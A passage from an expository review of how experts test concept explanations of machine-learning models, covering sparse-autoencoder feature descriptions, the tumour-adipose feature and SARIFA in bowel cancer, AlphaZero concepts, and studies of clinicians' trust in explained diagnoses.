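The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because the inactive passages did not have to resemble the active ones. Someone with only a rough idea of "bone" can see that it has nothing to do with a passage about asthma. All three mistakes were misses, in which the experts expected the feature to be inactive but it was active. Such misses happen when a description is narrower than the feature.

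Another example from the same study shows how such a description could mislead a doctor. For a question about preventing abdominal aortic aneurysms, the system's second result was an article that calls Alzheimer's disease incurable but preventable. The article strongly activated a feature labelled "venous thromboembolism prevention" (preventing blood clots in veins), which supplied more than half of the match between the article and the question. The feature probably responds to disease prevention in general, and the passages that activated it most happened to be about clots. The full description may be broader than the label, but a doctor who relied on the label would not have expected the feature to activate on an article about Alzheimer's disease.

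This bias arises whenever people name a concept from its strongest examples alone. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 skin photographs, 300 of which show an atypical pigment network. If the pigment network activates the feature most strongly, the top 20 photographs may all show one. A dermatologist who sees only those will confidently name the feature "atypical pigment network". If she instead saw 20 photographs drawn at random from the 1,000, only about six would show an atypical network, and she would look for a different name.

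In an example from language, Li and colleagues describe a concept that responded to expressions in LaTeX, a system for typesetting scientific documents. GPT-4, which was given only a few examples, described the concept in terms of mathematical symbols and markup, and then failed to predict much of its activity.

MedGemma's predictions also got worse for weaker activity. It gave an average probability of 0.45 that a feature was active when the feature was among the five strongest in a passage, but only 0.21 when the feature ranked 16th to 20th, even though these features were active too. Bouchacourt and Brison see the decline as a good sign because it means the descriptions also predict how strongly a feature responds. That is reasonable, since a passage that only touches on bones should activate "bone" less. But someone who relies on the description will miss many of the weaker cases. The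 main test left out the weakest ones altogether, because it counted a feature as active only if it ranked in a passage's top 20.

The remedy is to choose the cases for a prediction test so that each way of being wrong has a chance to show up:

- **Active cases of every strength.** If some of the weaker ones don't fit the name, the name is too narrow.
- **Inactive cases that fit the name.** If there are many, the name is too broad, or another feature has taken over part of the concept.
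- **Near misses.** These are inactive cases that resemble the active ones but lack the named property. An expert who can't tell them apart from active cases has only understood the general subject.

Near misses for "atypical pigment network" would include lesions with a typical network, and lesions with dark, uneven colouring but no network. Including them makes the test harder, so 80% accuracy with near misses may be better evidence than 90% with random cases. Readers therefore need to know which kind of cases a study used, as well as the accuracy it found.

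A name that fits only a feature's strong activity may be good enough for explaining decisions if the feature's weak activity never affects them. But someone first has to measure whether it does.

### Faults that appear only side by side

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) follow part of this advice in *DECODE*. DECODE is a program for checking descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. They tried it on 16,384 features from the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, it takes 20 examples, five from each of four activity levels, so that weak examples count as much as strong ones. It also displays descriptions written by three language models.

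Three researchers tested the program for about two hours each. One had a master's degree and two were doctoral students, and all three had worked on interpreting models. They were thus experts on features, whereas Doctolib's clinicians were experts on the subject that the features were about. They sorted features into five groups:

- features with a good description
- features whose description misses a pattern in the spelling or wording
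- features whose description misses the context, such as the topic or tone
- features with no coherent pattern to describe
- pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily

Two features from the last group show why that group needs a separate check. One was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The other was active only on "state". Each had an accurate description and would probably pass all four tests on its own. A researcher noticed the problem only when the program put their examples side by side. The first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Chanin and colleagues call this kind of arbitrary exception absorption.

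A prediction test could have found the exception if it had included "state" as a case for the first feature. The strongest examples of a feature's nearest neighbours are therefore a good source of cases that fit the feature's name but do not activate it. This would also work for a "pigment network" feature that does not activate on atypical networks, since those networks would be the strongest examples of the neighbouring feature.

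Arbitrary splits appear to be rare. The researchers labelled some features by hand, and a classifier trained on their labels sorted the rest. The final counts were 57, 18 and 42 features out of 16,384. But the program ruled out splits for features whose directions were not similar enough to any other, and the researchers may have missed many of the remaining splits. Each researcher's session found only 23% to 44% of the splits identified in a later set of reference labels.

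The most common fault by far was the lack of any coherent pattern. In each of the three sessions, 43% to 46% of features were labeled this way, while 45% to 51% had a good description. These shares are rough, because each researcher gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier's labels were much less accurate than theirs. The researchers also differed in how strictly they judged whether a feature was well described. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.66, and only 33 features had a final label from more than one researcher.

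One researcher wanted to type in their own text to see whether a feature would respond. Experts could then use a feature's description to make a prediction and test it immediately. For example, an expert who suspects an exception for "state" could try the word instead of hoping that it appears among 20 fixed examples.

### Can a language model be the judge?

No group of experts can run these tests on 16,384 features, so researchers often have language models do it. One model writes a description of a feature, and another model, or sometimes the same one, uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. The description scores high if the predictions match the feature's actual activity. This is the prediction test with a model in place of the expert, and a description can fail it in the same way.

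Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to compute a score of this kind twice for the same concepts, and the two sets of scores had a correlation below 0.9, the usual minimum for a repeatable test. For inputs, the score's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.77 between two people's ratings. A much cheaper measure, based on how similar in meaning the concept's strongest words are, did about as well, at 0.56. For outputs, GPT-4's score had almost no relation to the human ratings (0.09), which makes sense because it only measures what the concept responds to. Newer models may do better, but their scores would need the same check.

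The doctors' correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that they are better at this than MedGemma, whose correlation was 0.44 in the same study. MedGemma's figure is an average over all the features it could score, while the doctors saw only some of the best ones. The doctors' figure also benefits from combining five opinions. A fair comparison would require MedGemma to judge the same 30 passages.

Several language models can also check each other. DECODE splits the three models' descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates

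consensus = ⅓ × Σ (m − 1)/2 × w

The sum is over all groups, *m* is the number of models that contributed to a group, and *w* is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each model divides a weight of 1 among its phrases. If every model writes one phrase, the consensus is 1 when all three agree, 0.33 when two agree, and 0 when none do. Like agreement between experts, this measures consistency, so three models that share a misconception can still score 1.

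The three researchers used this consensus in different ways. One could not find a pattern in a feature's examples and turned to the models' suggestion, "careful examination of records", but rejected it after finding several mismatches with the examples. Another researcher read the models' suggestions before the examples. For one feature, the suggestion was "missing". The researcher looked for that idea, found few matches and marked the description as inadequate, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The suggestion was right, and reading it first seems to have made the researcher search too literally. The same researcher reversed two other judgments in this way.

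Kim and colleagues recommend showing experts the examples before the machine's description. The two researchers who worked in that order had no such reversals, though with only three people, the difference could easily be due to the individuals rather than the order. The advice is still sensible, because an expert who writes her own description first can't be copying the machine's. Sun and colleagues' evidence for using language models as judges lacks this safeguard. Workers gave the models' summaries average scores of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5, but they could see the summaries when they judged.

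The DECODE study also compared the researchers with a simple rule that sorted features by automatic measures, mainly the language models' scores. One of the study's authors assigned the reference labels for 233 features and consulted a language model's reasons for its own labels, so the reference labels are not an independent standard. The rule's average F1 over the five groups was 0.36, close to the 0.37 to 0.41 of the researchers' individual sessions. But the researchers scored 0.60 to 0.65 on the features they had labelled by hand. Most of the sessions' errors came from the classifier that extended those labels to other features.

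The rule and the researchers also made different mistakes. The rule correctly identified 84% of the well-described features, while the researchers identified 55% to 75% across their sessions. But the rule identified only 10% of the features without a coherent pattern, compared with 67% to 87% for the researchers. It labelled 58% of these incoherent features as well described.

If these rates held for all 16,384 features, and about 47% were well described and 45% incoherent, as the researchers' sessions suggest, then about two in five of the rule's approvals would go to features with no pattern to describe. The real share may be lower because the reference set contained many difficult features, and a better rule could surely reduce it. But an expert who receives a list of concepts that a language model has approved should still expect some of them to have no coherent meaning.

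A language model's approval is even weaker evidence if the concepts were trained to get it. During training, ECO-Concept uses GPT-4o to summarise its concepts and GPT-4o mini to mark the matching words in new texts, then adjusts the concepts to fit those marks better. A high score from the same models afterwards would be unsurprising. The workers who looked for intruders had no part in the training, so their scores of 70% to 90% are much better evidence that people can find meaning in these concepts.

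## Can a discovered concept become one that experts recognise and use?

A new diagnostic sign usually takes years to get into a medical textbook. Doctors have to define it, learn it, agree on when it is present in real patients and show that it predicts something they care about. One discovered concept, a pattern of bowel cancer cells next to fat, has got unusually far through this process, although it changed during it.

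### From 200 groups of patches to one feature

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a model that predicts how likely a patient is to die of bowel cancer. They used tissue slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, with stage II or III tumours. Better predictions would be useful at these stages, partly because chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small share of stage II patients. The model learned from patches of tumour tissue and patients' survival times, without being told which features to look for. In two validation sets from the same archive, with 1,239 and 738 patients, its AUC for predicting death from the disease within five years was 0.70 and 0.69.

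Wulczyn and colleagues then tried to reproduce the model's risk scores with a formula. Known clinical features, such as tumour depth, spread to lymph nodes and age, explained only 18% of the variance in the scores between patients. So the researchers clustered 100,000 tumour patches into 200 groups by appearance, and calculated the percentage of each patient's patches in each group. These percentages explained 73% of the variance in the first validation set and 80% in the second. The percentages for just ten groups explained 57% and 61%, so the improvement over the clinical features isn't just due to having more numbers in the formula.

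Pathologists described typical patches from those ten groups. One group, linked to lower risk scores, contained out-of-focus regions, which are a fault of the scan rather than a property of the cancer. The group most strongly linked to high scores showed small clusters of tumour cells next to a large area of fat. The cells were moderately or poorly differentiated, meaning they had lost much of the structure of normal tissue. Wulczyn and colleagues named this group the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. The model gave TAF patches an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group. The percentage of TAF patches alone predicted deaths almost as well as the whole model, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with the model's 0.68.

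TAF predicted survival even among patients whose tumours were in the same depth category. This comparison matters because much of the fat around the bowel lies outside its muscle wall, so TAF might only indicate that a tumour has grown deep, which doctors already record.

### Why explained variance doesn't prove that the model used the feature

The 200 groups came from a separate network, not from the survival model. That network measures how similar two images look, and it was trained on ordinary photographs rather than tissue. The researchers tried eight numbers of groups, from 10 to 500, and kept the one whose ten best features explained the survival model's scores most fully. The groups are therefore a description of the slides that correlates well with the model's scores.

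Such a correlation can be very high even for a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model responds only to ragged tumour edges, which mostly occur where a tumour grows into fat. If the amount of tumour next to fat correlates at 0.9 with raggedness, it explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the scores, yet replacing all the fat with other tissue would not change them. This is plausible because Wulczyn and colleagues point out that TAF looks much like irregular growth at the edge of a tumour, which pathologists have studied for years.

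The patch scores are better evidence. The model processes each patch separately and then averages the results to get the patient's score, so patches with very high scores push that score up. The model must be responding to something in the TAF patches, which could be the fat, the disorganised cells beside it, or the two together. To find out, someone would have to change one and leave the other alone, as in other tests of faithfulness.

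### Five people learn to see it

Five people, all authors of the study, then took a test to see whether they could recognise TAF. Two were anatomic pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, and three were not.

The learners first studied 50 TAF patches. Half were the most typical of the group, and half were random members, included to show how much the group varied. The learners then practised on 50 more patches and learned afterwards which ones the clustering algorithm had called TAF. The test had 200 new patches, 100 from the TAF group and 100 drawn at random from the rest of the tumour tissue. Nobody removed patches that looked wrong to a pathologist.

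The two pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5% of patches, and the three others on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. These results show that people can quickly learn the feature from examples. However, the test was fairly easy. It used random tumour patches rather than near misses, and many of them probably contain little fat, so someone who just looked for fat might also have done well.

It's odd that the pathologists did no better than the others, and their mistakes suggest a reason. An answer counted as a mistake if it didn't match the clustering algorithm. The two pathologists made 26 and 19 mistakes but agreed with each other on 93.5% of patches. They disagreed on only 13, and one of them was wrong each time. The other 32 mistakes must have come from 16 patches that both got wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only two or three patches.

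Some of those 16 patches may simply have been hard. But the pathologists seem to have shared an idea of TAF that differed slightly from the algorithm's, and on those patches they agreed with each other but not with the algorithm.

### From patches to patients

Recognising a feature in a patch half a millimetre across is much easier than judging a whole patient, who may have a dozen or more slides. The follow-up test therefore used complete cases from the University of Milano-Bicocca in Italy. Two pathologists learned to recognise TAF from example images and then reviewed the slides of 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer. They judged by eye, without the model, whether TAF was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

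They found TAF in 46% of the patients. After adjustment for stage, those patients had a hazard ratio for death of 1.55, meaning their risk of dying at any given time was 1.55 times that of patients without TAF. For widespread TAF, the hazard ratio was 1.87. The pathologists' agreement on whether TAF was widespread had a kappa of 0.69. In the patch test, where half of the patches were TAF, their 93.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87. Some drop in agreement was to be expected, because the pathologists had to judge how much TAF was present, while the patch test needed only a yes or no.

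Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this, to its authors' knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The test shows that experts at another hospital can successfully use a discovered concept. It is less clear that the feature was new, because a group of pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had described something very similar in 2021, the same year TAF appeared.

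### The pathologists' own version

The Augsburg group called its marker SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, in at least one spot at its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or reactive scar-like tissue in between.

Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two concepts, TAF and SARIFA, in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. The team included members of both groups. Two pathologists checked each patch published in the TAF study against the SARIFA definition.

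| Patches from the TAF study | Number | Meet the SARIFA definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most typical TAF patches | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| Random TAF patches for learning | 25 | 16 (64%) |
| TAF patches for practice | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| TAF patches in the test | 100 | 63 (63%) |
| Patches outside the TAF group | 125 | 0 (0%) |

Of the 175 TAF patches, 117 (66.9%) met the definition. That figure is slightly high because it includes the 25 most typical patches. Among the 125 patches known to be randomly drawn, 79 (63%) met it.

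In the group's 25 most typical patches, the tumour always touched fat directly, so a pathologist who saw only those patches could have named the group "direct contact between tumour and fat". That name would be wrong for more than a third of patches chosen at random from the group. In many of these, a thin layer of other tissue separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus from the tumour touched it. Some had no cancer cells at the fat, only inflammatory cells or small clusters of nerve cells that resembled cancer cells.

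The two reviewers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87. They most often disagreed about whether the cells touched the fat or a narrow rim of tissue separated the two.

Reitsam and colleagues also looked for TAF in 138 patients from a public American collection whose tumours were SARIFA-negative, and found it in 45. These 45 did not have significantly worse survival than the other 93, which suggests that the risk comes from direct contact rather than mere closeness. But 138 patients are too few to settle this. By a standard formula, a comparison with this split needs about 186 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.55, the figure for TAF in the Italian patients. Overall survival was worse with TAF, though not significantly (p = 0.22), so TAF without direct contact may still carry some risk.

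Consistent with this, genes for fat metabolism were most active in SARIFA-positive tumours, less active in tumours with only TAF and least active in those with neither, although the difference between the first two groups was not significant for the main genes. Several of these genes are also highly active in fat cells, so a tissue sample that happened to include more fat might show the same pattern.

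### Did the experts confirm the model's concept or replace it?

The evidence for SARIFA has grown since then. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled the published results for bowel cancer. Across seven groups totalling 5,932 patients, SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). For death from any cause, it was 1.53 in 4,545 people. The results varied little between groups, and kappas for agreement between pathologists ranged from 0.77 to 0.92.

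All six studies used existing records, and Reitsam, Märkl or their collaborators were involved in at least four of them. The studies also adjusted for different factors. Still, a large Finnish study found the same link, and SARIFA predicted worse survival even among tumours of the same depth. The meta-analysis proposes another name, "tumour–adipocyte contact", because it describes what a pathologist sees. According to Reitsam and colleagues, no marker discovered by a deep-learning model had entered routine pathology as of 2024.

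None of this evidence is about the survival model, because the meta-analysis pools pathologists' judgments of direct contact and the model's group of patches had looser boundaries. The experts' concept is narrower than the one the algorithm found and easier to define, which is probably an improvement for medicine. Two pathologists can apply the rule "directly touching" to the same cell, whereas "close to" needs a cut-off that nobody has set.

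SARIFA could be a worse explanation of the model than TAF. Suppose a hospital uses the survival model and tells pathologists that a high score means "tumour in direct contact with fat". In the American collection, about a third of the SARIFA-negative tumours still had TAF. If the model gives such a tumour a high score, a pathologist who looks for direct contact won't find any and will conclude that the model made a mistake, even though it may have responded to the same feature as always.

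A simple comparison of the model's scores for published TAF patches with and without direct contact would show which name suits the model better. The scores do vary, with the middle half of all TAF patches ranging from 1.66 to 3.74. If the patches with contact were mostly at the top of that range, SARIFA would be a good description of what the model detects. If both kinds scored equally, the model would be responding to something broader, and the pathologists would have replaced its concept with a better one.

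Results from other models support some version of the concept but do not settle which one. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (Krogue and colleagues, 2023) found that the group of patches most strongly linked to spread showed fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. Only 11 of the 35 published patches meet the SARIFA definition. Krogue and colleagues warn that a machine-made group may be too mixed for any precise definition to fit every patch in it. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), an analysis of more than 4,000 patients, found direct contact more often in patients whom a deep-learning model had rated as high-risk. This is again a correlation, and the high-risk patients also had more of the risk factors that pathologists already know.

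### Teaching a concept without a name

The pathologists needed a definition because they have to report what they see, but a chess expert can show she has learned a concept just by choosing better moves. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025) with concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that separate the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. Most of these directions are no use to people, so the researchers kept only those that passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn the concept from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones, with training on unrelated positions as the control. Second, the concept had to be more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human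 games, since grandmasters would otherwise already know it.

Next, four leading grandmasters each chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and then chose moves in new positions. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the beginning.

This goes further than recognising TAF, because the concept changed what the experts did. But the filters included a control only for the weaker program, not for the grandmasters. Without a second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Better moves also don't show what the grandmasters learned. Like the pathologists in Augsburg, they may have formed their own concept that overlaps with the program's. Telling the two apart would require positions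 where they lead to different moves.

### Describing what changes in an altered image

Another way to involve experts is to alter an image and ask them what changed. A counterfactual image is a copy of a real image that a generator has altered until a classifier gives a different answer. If the classifier's answer for a photograph of a mole changes from "benign" to "malignant", a dermatologist can compare the two versions and describe the difference. This reverses the order of evidence in TAF, because the classifier's response to the change is known before the change has been identified.

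DeGrave and colleagues did this in 2023 with five classifiers of skin lesions, and two dermatologists described the differences. These included signs that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion, and others that they don't, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

In 2024, Lang and colleagues at Google used a similar method on eight prediction tasks, with photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest x-rays. A panel from several disciplines reviewed the changes that most affected each prediction. The panel recognised some as known medical signs and attributed others to the circumstances in which the data arose, not to the body. A few looked medically plausible but new, and the researchers offered these as hypotheses for further study. TAF was also a hypothesis in 2021, before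 anyone had tested it on patients elsewhere.

An expert's description of a counterfactual image can miss the change that affected the model's output. A generator can change several things at once, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' tests, and an expert will naturally mention those she has words for. If the altered mole has a darker centre and slightly bluer skin around it, a dermatologist may report the centre because it makes medical sense, even if the classifier responded only to the skin. Experts' descriptions therefore need a second test, in which someone changes only the property the expert named and checks whether the output still changes.

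Some discovered features have causes that no expert could see in a single image. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on images of prostate tissue, including two scans each of 8,141 samples. Because the tissue was the same, any feature that reliably differed between the two scans had to reflect the scanning or preparation. The researchers found such features and switched them off before training a model to predict relapse, which made its predictions more robust on images from other set-ups.

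### Names that come from old outlines

With TAF, the algorithm found a pattern and pathologists then worked out what it was. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) instead starts from tissue patterns that pathologists have already outlined and looks for features that match them.

Their system grades prostate cancer. A sparse autoencoder describes each small square of tissue, about 0.03 mm across, with about 48 active features out of 2,048. A second network computes the Gleason patterns from all of these features. To name the features, the researchers used outlines that three pathologists had drawn on each image for the GleasonXAI study. A program adjusted the autoencoder so that a limited number of features could predict the share of pathologists who had marked each square as, for example, "cribriform glands".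 The features it selected got that name.

The program named 69 features after six tissue patterns. The pathologists had outlined nine patterns, but three dropped out because two or more pathologists had too rarely marked them in the same place. These three include compressed glands and single cells, on which the pathologists had agreed poorly. Agreement between pathologists thus roughly determined which patterns the program could use as names.

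The table shows how well each name's combined features matched the outlines on images from panels of pathologists that the alignment had not used. The last column shows how many features fit their own name better than any other name.

| Name | Features | AUC | Fit their own name best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.92 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.90 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.76 | 10 |
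| Cords of tumour cells | 15 | 0.95 | 14 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 12 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside the tumour) | 5 | 0.72 | 1 |

A high AUC doesn't show that a feature is specific to one pattern. The features for solid groups locate them almost as well as the features for cords locate cords, but only 3 of the 12 are more specific to solid groups than to anything else. The two patterns often occur together and share most of their features, so a map labelled "solid groups" could score 0.94 while responding mostly to cords.

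Zafeiriou and colleagues also tested whether the grade depends on the named features, which Wulczyn and colleagues could not determine from explained variance. When they set the features for one Gleason pattern to zero, the number of squares the network assigned to that pattern fell by 98% for pattern 3, 49% for pattern 4 and 90% for pattern 5. Removing the same number of unnamed features, chosen at random from those active about as often, had much smaller effects in all 20 attempts for each pattern.

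This is strong evidence that the network uses these features. However, the random features matched the named ones in how often they were active but not necessarily in how strongly, so part of the difference may come from removing more activity. The evidence that the features are named correctly is also weaker. Removing the cord features took away 69% of the pattern 5 squares, compared with 81% for the solid group features and 65% for just the five comedonecrosis features. These add up to far more than 100%, largely because the sets overlap. A pathologist who read that comedonecrosis accounted for a grade would be relying on features that mostly fit another name better.

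Because the names are tied to fixed outlines, rerunning the method recovers them. In seven runs, three of them with newly trained autoencoders, the AUC of five of the six maps changed by less than 0.01. For the sixth, comedonecrosis, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. The combined maps therefore largely avoid the problem of concepts disappearing after retraining, although the individual features may still differ. However, the method can't name anything the pathologists did not outline. About half of the pattern 4 squares were still classified as pattern 4 after all the named pattern 4 features were removed, so the network must find evidence for that pattern elsewhere. If the prostate had an equivalent of TAF, it would be among the 1,979 unnamed features.

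Pathologists did not choose or review any of the 69 names. A program matched the features to outlines that pathologists had drawn for an earlier study, and other pathologists' outlines and grades served as the check. This is enough to test whether a map is in the right place. To learn whether "cribriform" is the right word for one of the 24 features with that name, a pathologist would have to look at where that feature is active by itself, including places nobody outlined. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest a different study as the next step, in which pathologists would grade biopsies using the maps and could remove features to see how the grade changes.

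## Do experts notice when a concept explanation is wrong?

A useful study would have pathologists grade biopsies with Zafeiriou and colleagues' maps and record whether they noticed when a map was wrong. Doctors face the same problem of spotting errors whenever they use concept explanations. For example, a dermatologist sees a lesion, the model's diagnosis and a few concepts given as reasons, and has to decide whether to rely on the diagnosis. The concepts help her only if they make her better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones.

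### What she can see in the case

Suppose a model calls a lesion a melanoma and gives an atypical pigment network as the reason. This explanation could mislead an expert in three ways.

| Error | Example | Can she see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The concept is absent | The network is regular | Usually, by looking at the lesion |
| The concept is present, but the decision doesn't depend on it | The network is atypical, but the model responded to ink | Not from the lesion and the explanation alone |
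| The concept is present, but the decision is wrong | The network is atypical, but the lesion is a harmless mole | Only if she can diagnose the lesion without the model |

The easiest error for experts to catch is an explanation that cites a concept absent from the input, although they often disagree about which concepts are absent. It is harder to tell whether the model used a concept that is present. Even changing the concept's value by hand may not show this, because the value can also carry information unrelated to the concept, a problem called leakage.

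Accurate concepts can even make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject. Some melanomas in Derm7pt have exactly the same concept labels as lesions that are not melanomas. If a model classifies them all as melanomas, its explanations for the misdiagnosed lesions can list features that are present and do suggest melanoma. A dermatologist who checks each feature and finds no mistake may become more confident in the wrong diagnosis than if she had seen no explanation.

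### How trust can rise while detection falls

As an invented example, suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 lesions correctly and 20 incorrectly. One group of dermatologists sees only the model's diagnoses, and a similar group also sees its concepts. Each lesion has only two possible diagnoses, so a dermatologist who rejects a wrong one gets the right answer.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and concepts |
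| --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnoses accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected (of 20) | 8 | 5 |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 68 | 73 |
| Average trust (1 to 10) | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The dermatologists who saw these explanations noticed fewer of the model's mistakes. They accepted more of its diagnoses, both right and wrong, and their accuracy rose because most of the diagnoses were right. Accepting every diagnosis would have given them even more correct answers, 80 in total. The explanations would therefore look successful in a study that measured only trust and accuracy.

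A study has to measure error detection, final accuracy and trust separately. Researchers also need to plant errors, so that they know what there was to notice. They can replace a concept with one that a panel agrees is absent, train a model on photographs with a misleading cue, or choose harmless lesions that look like melanomas. Most of the explanations should be right, or the experts will learn to distrust them all. Experts catch some mistakes without help, so a comparison group should see the same diagnoses without explanations.

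### What explanations reveal to people who don't know the answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured whether people can use a model's explanations to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the study's 19 experiments had 50 online workers. The explanations were either heat maps or pieces of the image matched with pieces of training images, rather than named concepts.

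In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. When heat maps from a method called GradCAM explained predictions about birds, people believed 72% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. The gap was largest for ProtoPNet, a model that matches parts of the bird to training photographs. People believed 73% of its right predictions and 54% of its wrong ones.

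In another task, people saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With GradCAM heat maps, people picked the correct bird in 71% of cases when the model had been right, but in only 26% when it had been wrong. When people were asked instead which bird the model had chosen, they could identify 54% of its wrong choices. So when the model was wrong, the heat maps gave people some idea of which bird it had chosen but almost no help in finding the correct one.

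Kim and colleagues chose birds because few of the workers would know them, and hid the species' names so that the workers couldn't use what they already knew. The results show how much people can learn from the explanations alone, and an ornithologist might notice much more. The study also had no group without explanations, because such a group would have had nothing to judge by. People may therefore have believed so many wrong predictions because they tend to trust computers, not because of the explanations.

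### 116 clinicians and a melanoma system

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested named concepts on specialists. The system looks for features such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion" and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that suggest melanoma. It names and outlines the features it finds.

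The 116 participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and a specialist nurse. Each diagnosed about 15 images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the system's diagnoses in the second and also saw its explanations in the third.

| | Alone | With diagnoses | With explanations too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
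| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | – | about 7.5 | about 7.8 |
| Average trust (1 to 10) | – | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

The diagnoses clearly made clinicians more accurate, but the small further gain with explanations could easily be due to chance. Confidence and trust rose significantly. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% and 18%, which sound larger than the changes in the table, probably because they are averages of relative changes. In such an average, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

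Clinicians also accepted more of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations. The increase of about 5 percentage points wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The explanations may not have affected how often clinicians noticed wrong diagnoses, but they probably didn't help much. If the system was right on 81% of the images, as it was in a separate test, the published rates imply that clinicians accepted about 80% of its right diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. This resembles the invented example, in which people accepted more of everything.

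The system's rule also means that every wrong diagnosis of melanoma comes with at least two features given as reasons. Some of those features must have been absent, and others must have been present in harmless moles. The researchers didn't plant errors or ask clinicians which features they disputed, so the study can't show whether clinicians noticed when a feature was absent. Everyone also went through the rounds in the same order with the same images, so part of the rise in confidence could come from practice.

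Other studies of medical images have had mixed results on whether explanations raise clinicians' trust in AI. According to the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, four of seven found that they did, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Even a consistent rise would not show whether clinicians trusted the AI's correct diagnoses more than its wrong ones.

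### Correcting the concepts by hand

When clinicians can change a concept's value, their changes record which concepts they doubted. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion. Each doctor diagnosed ten lesions as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis. The model used 22 of SkinCon's concepts and was right about seven of the ten lesions. Every doctor could adjust each concept with a slider and see the model's diagnosis change, and half also saw saliency maps.

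Seven of the doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes. About half looked like corrections, in which the doctor set a concept once to nearly 0 or nearly 1. The rest looked like experiments to see how the model would react. Overall, the changes tended to bring the concepts closer to the SkinCon labels, which suggests that the doctors could recognise wrongly reported concepts. But the model's diagnoses generally didn't improve, and only 14 of the changes altered a diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs concepts differently from doctors, though leakage could have a similar effect.

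The doctors were right about 78% of the lesions, whether or not they used the sliders. The model was right about 70%, but the study had no group of doctors who worked without explanations, so the doctors might have done as well without them.

Furby and colleagues measure trust by how often doctors agreed with the model. On lesions where the doctors left the sliders alone, they agreed with its original diagnosis 82% of the time. The researchers consider this too much trust in a model that was right 70% of the time. But a doctor can agree with a model, even when it is wrong, because she reached the same diagnosis herself. The published rates imply that the doctors agreed with about 90% of the model's right diagnoses and half of its wrong ones. These numbers are more informative than overall agreement, but they don't show whether the model caused any of the shared mistakes.

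In a larger experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Half of the players had an accurate model, and the other half had a model trained on a deck with unusual aces and sevens, so it made more mistakes with an ordinary deck. This comes close to planting wrong concepts.

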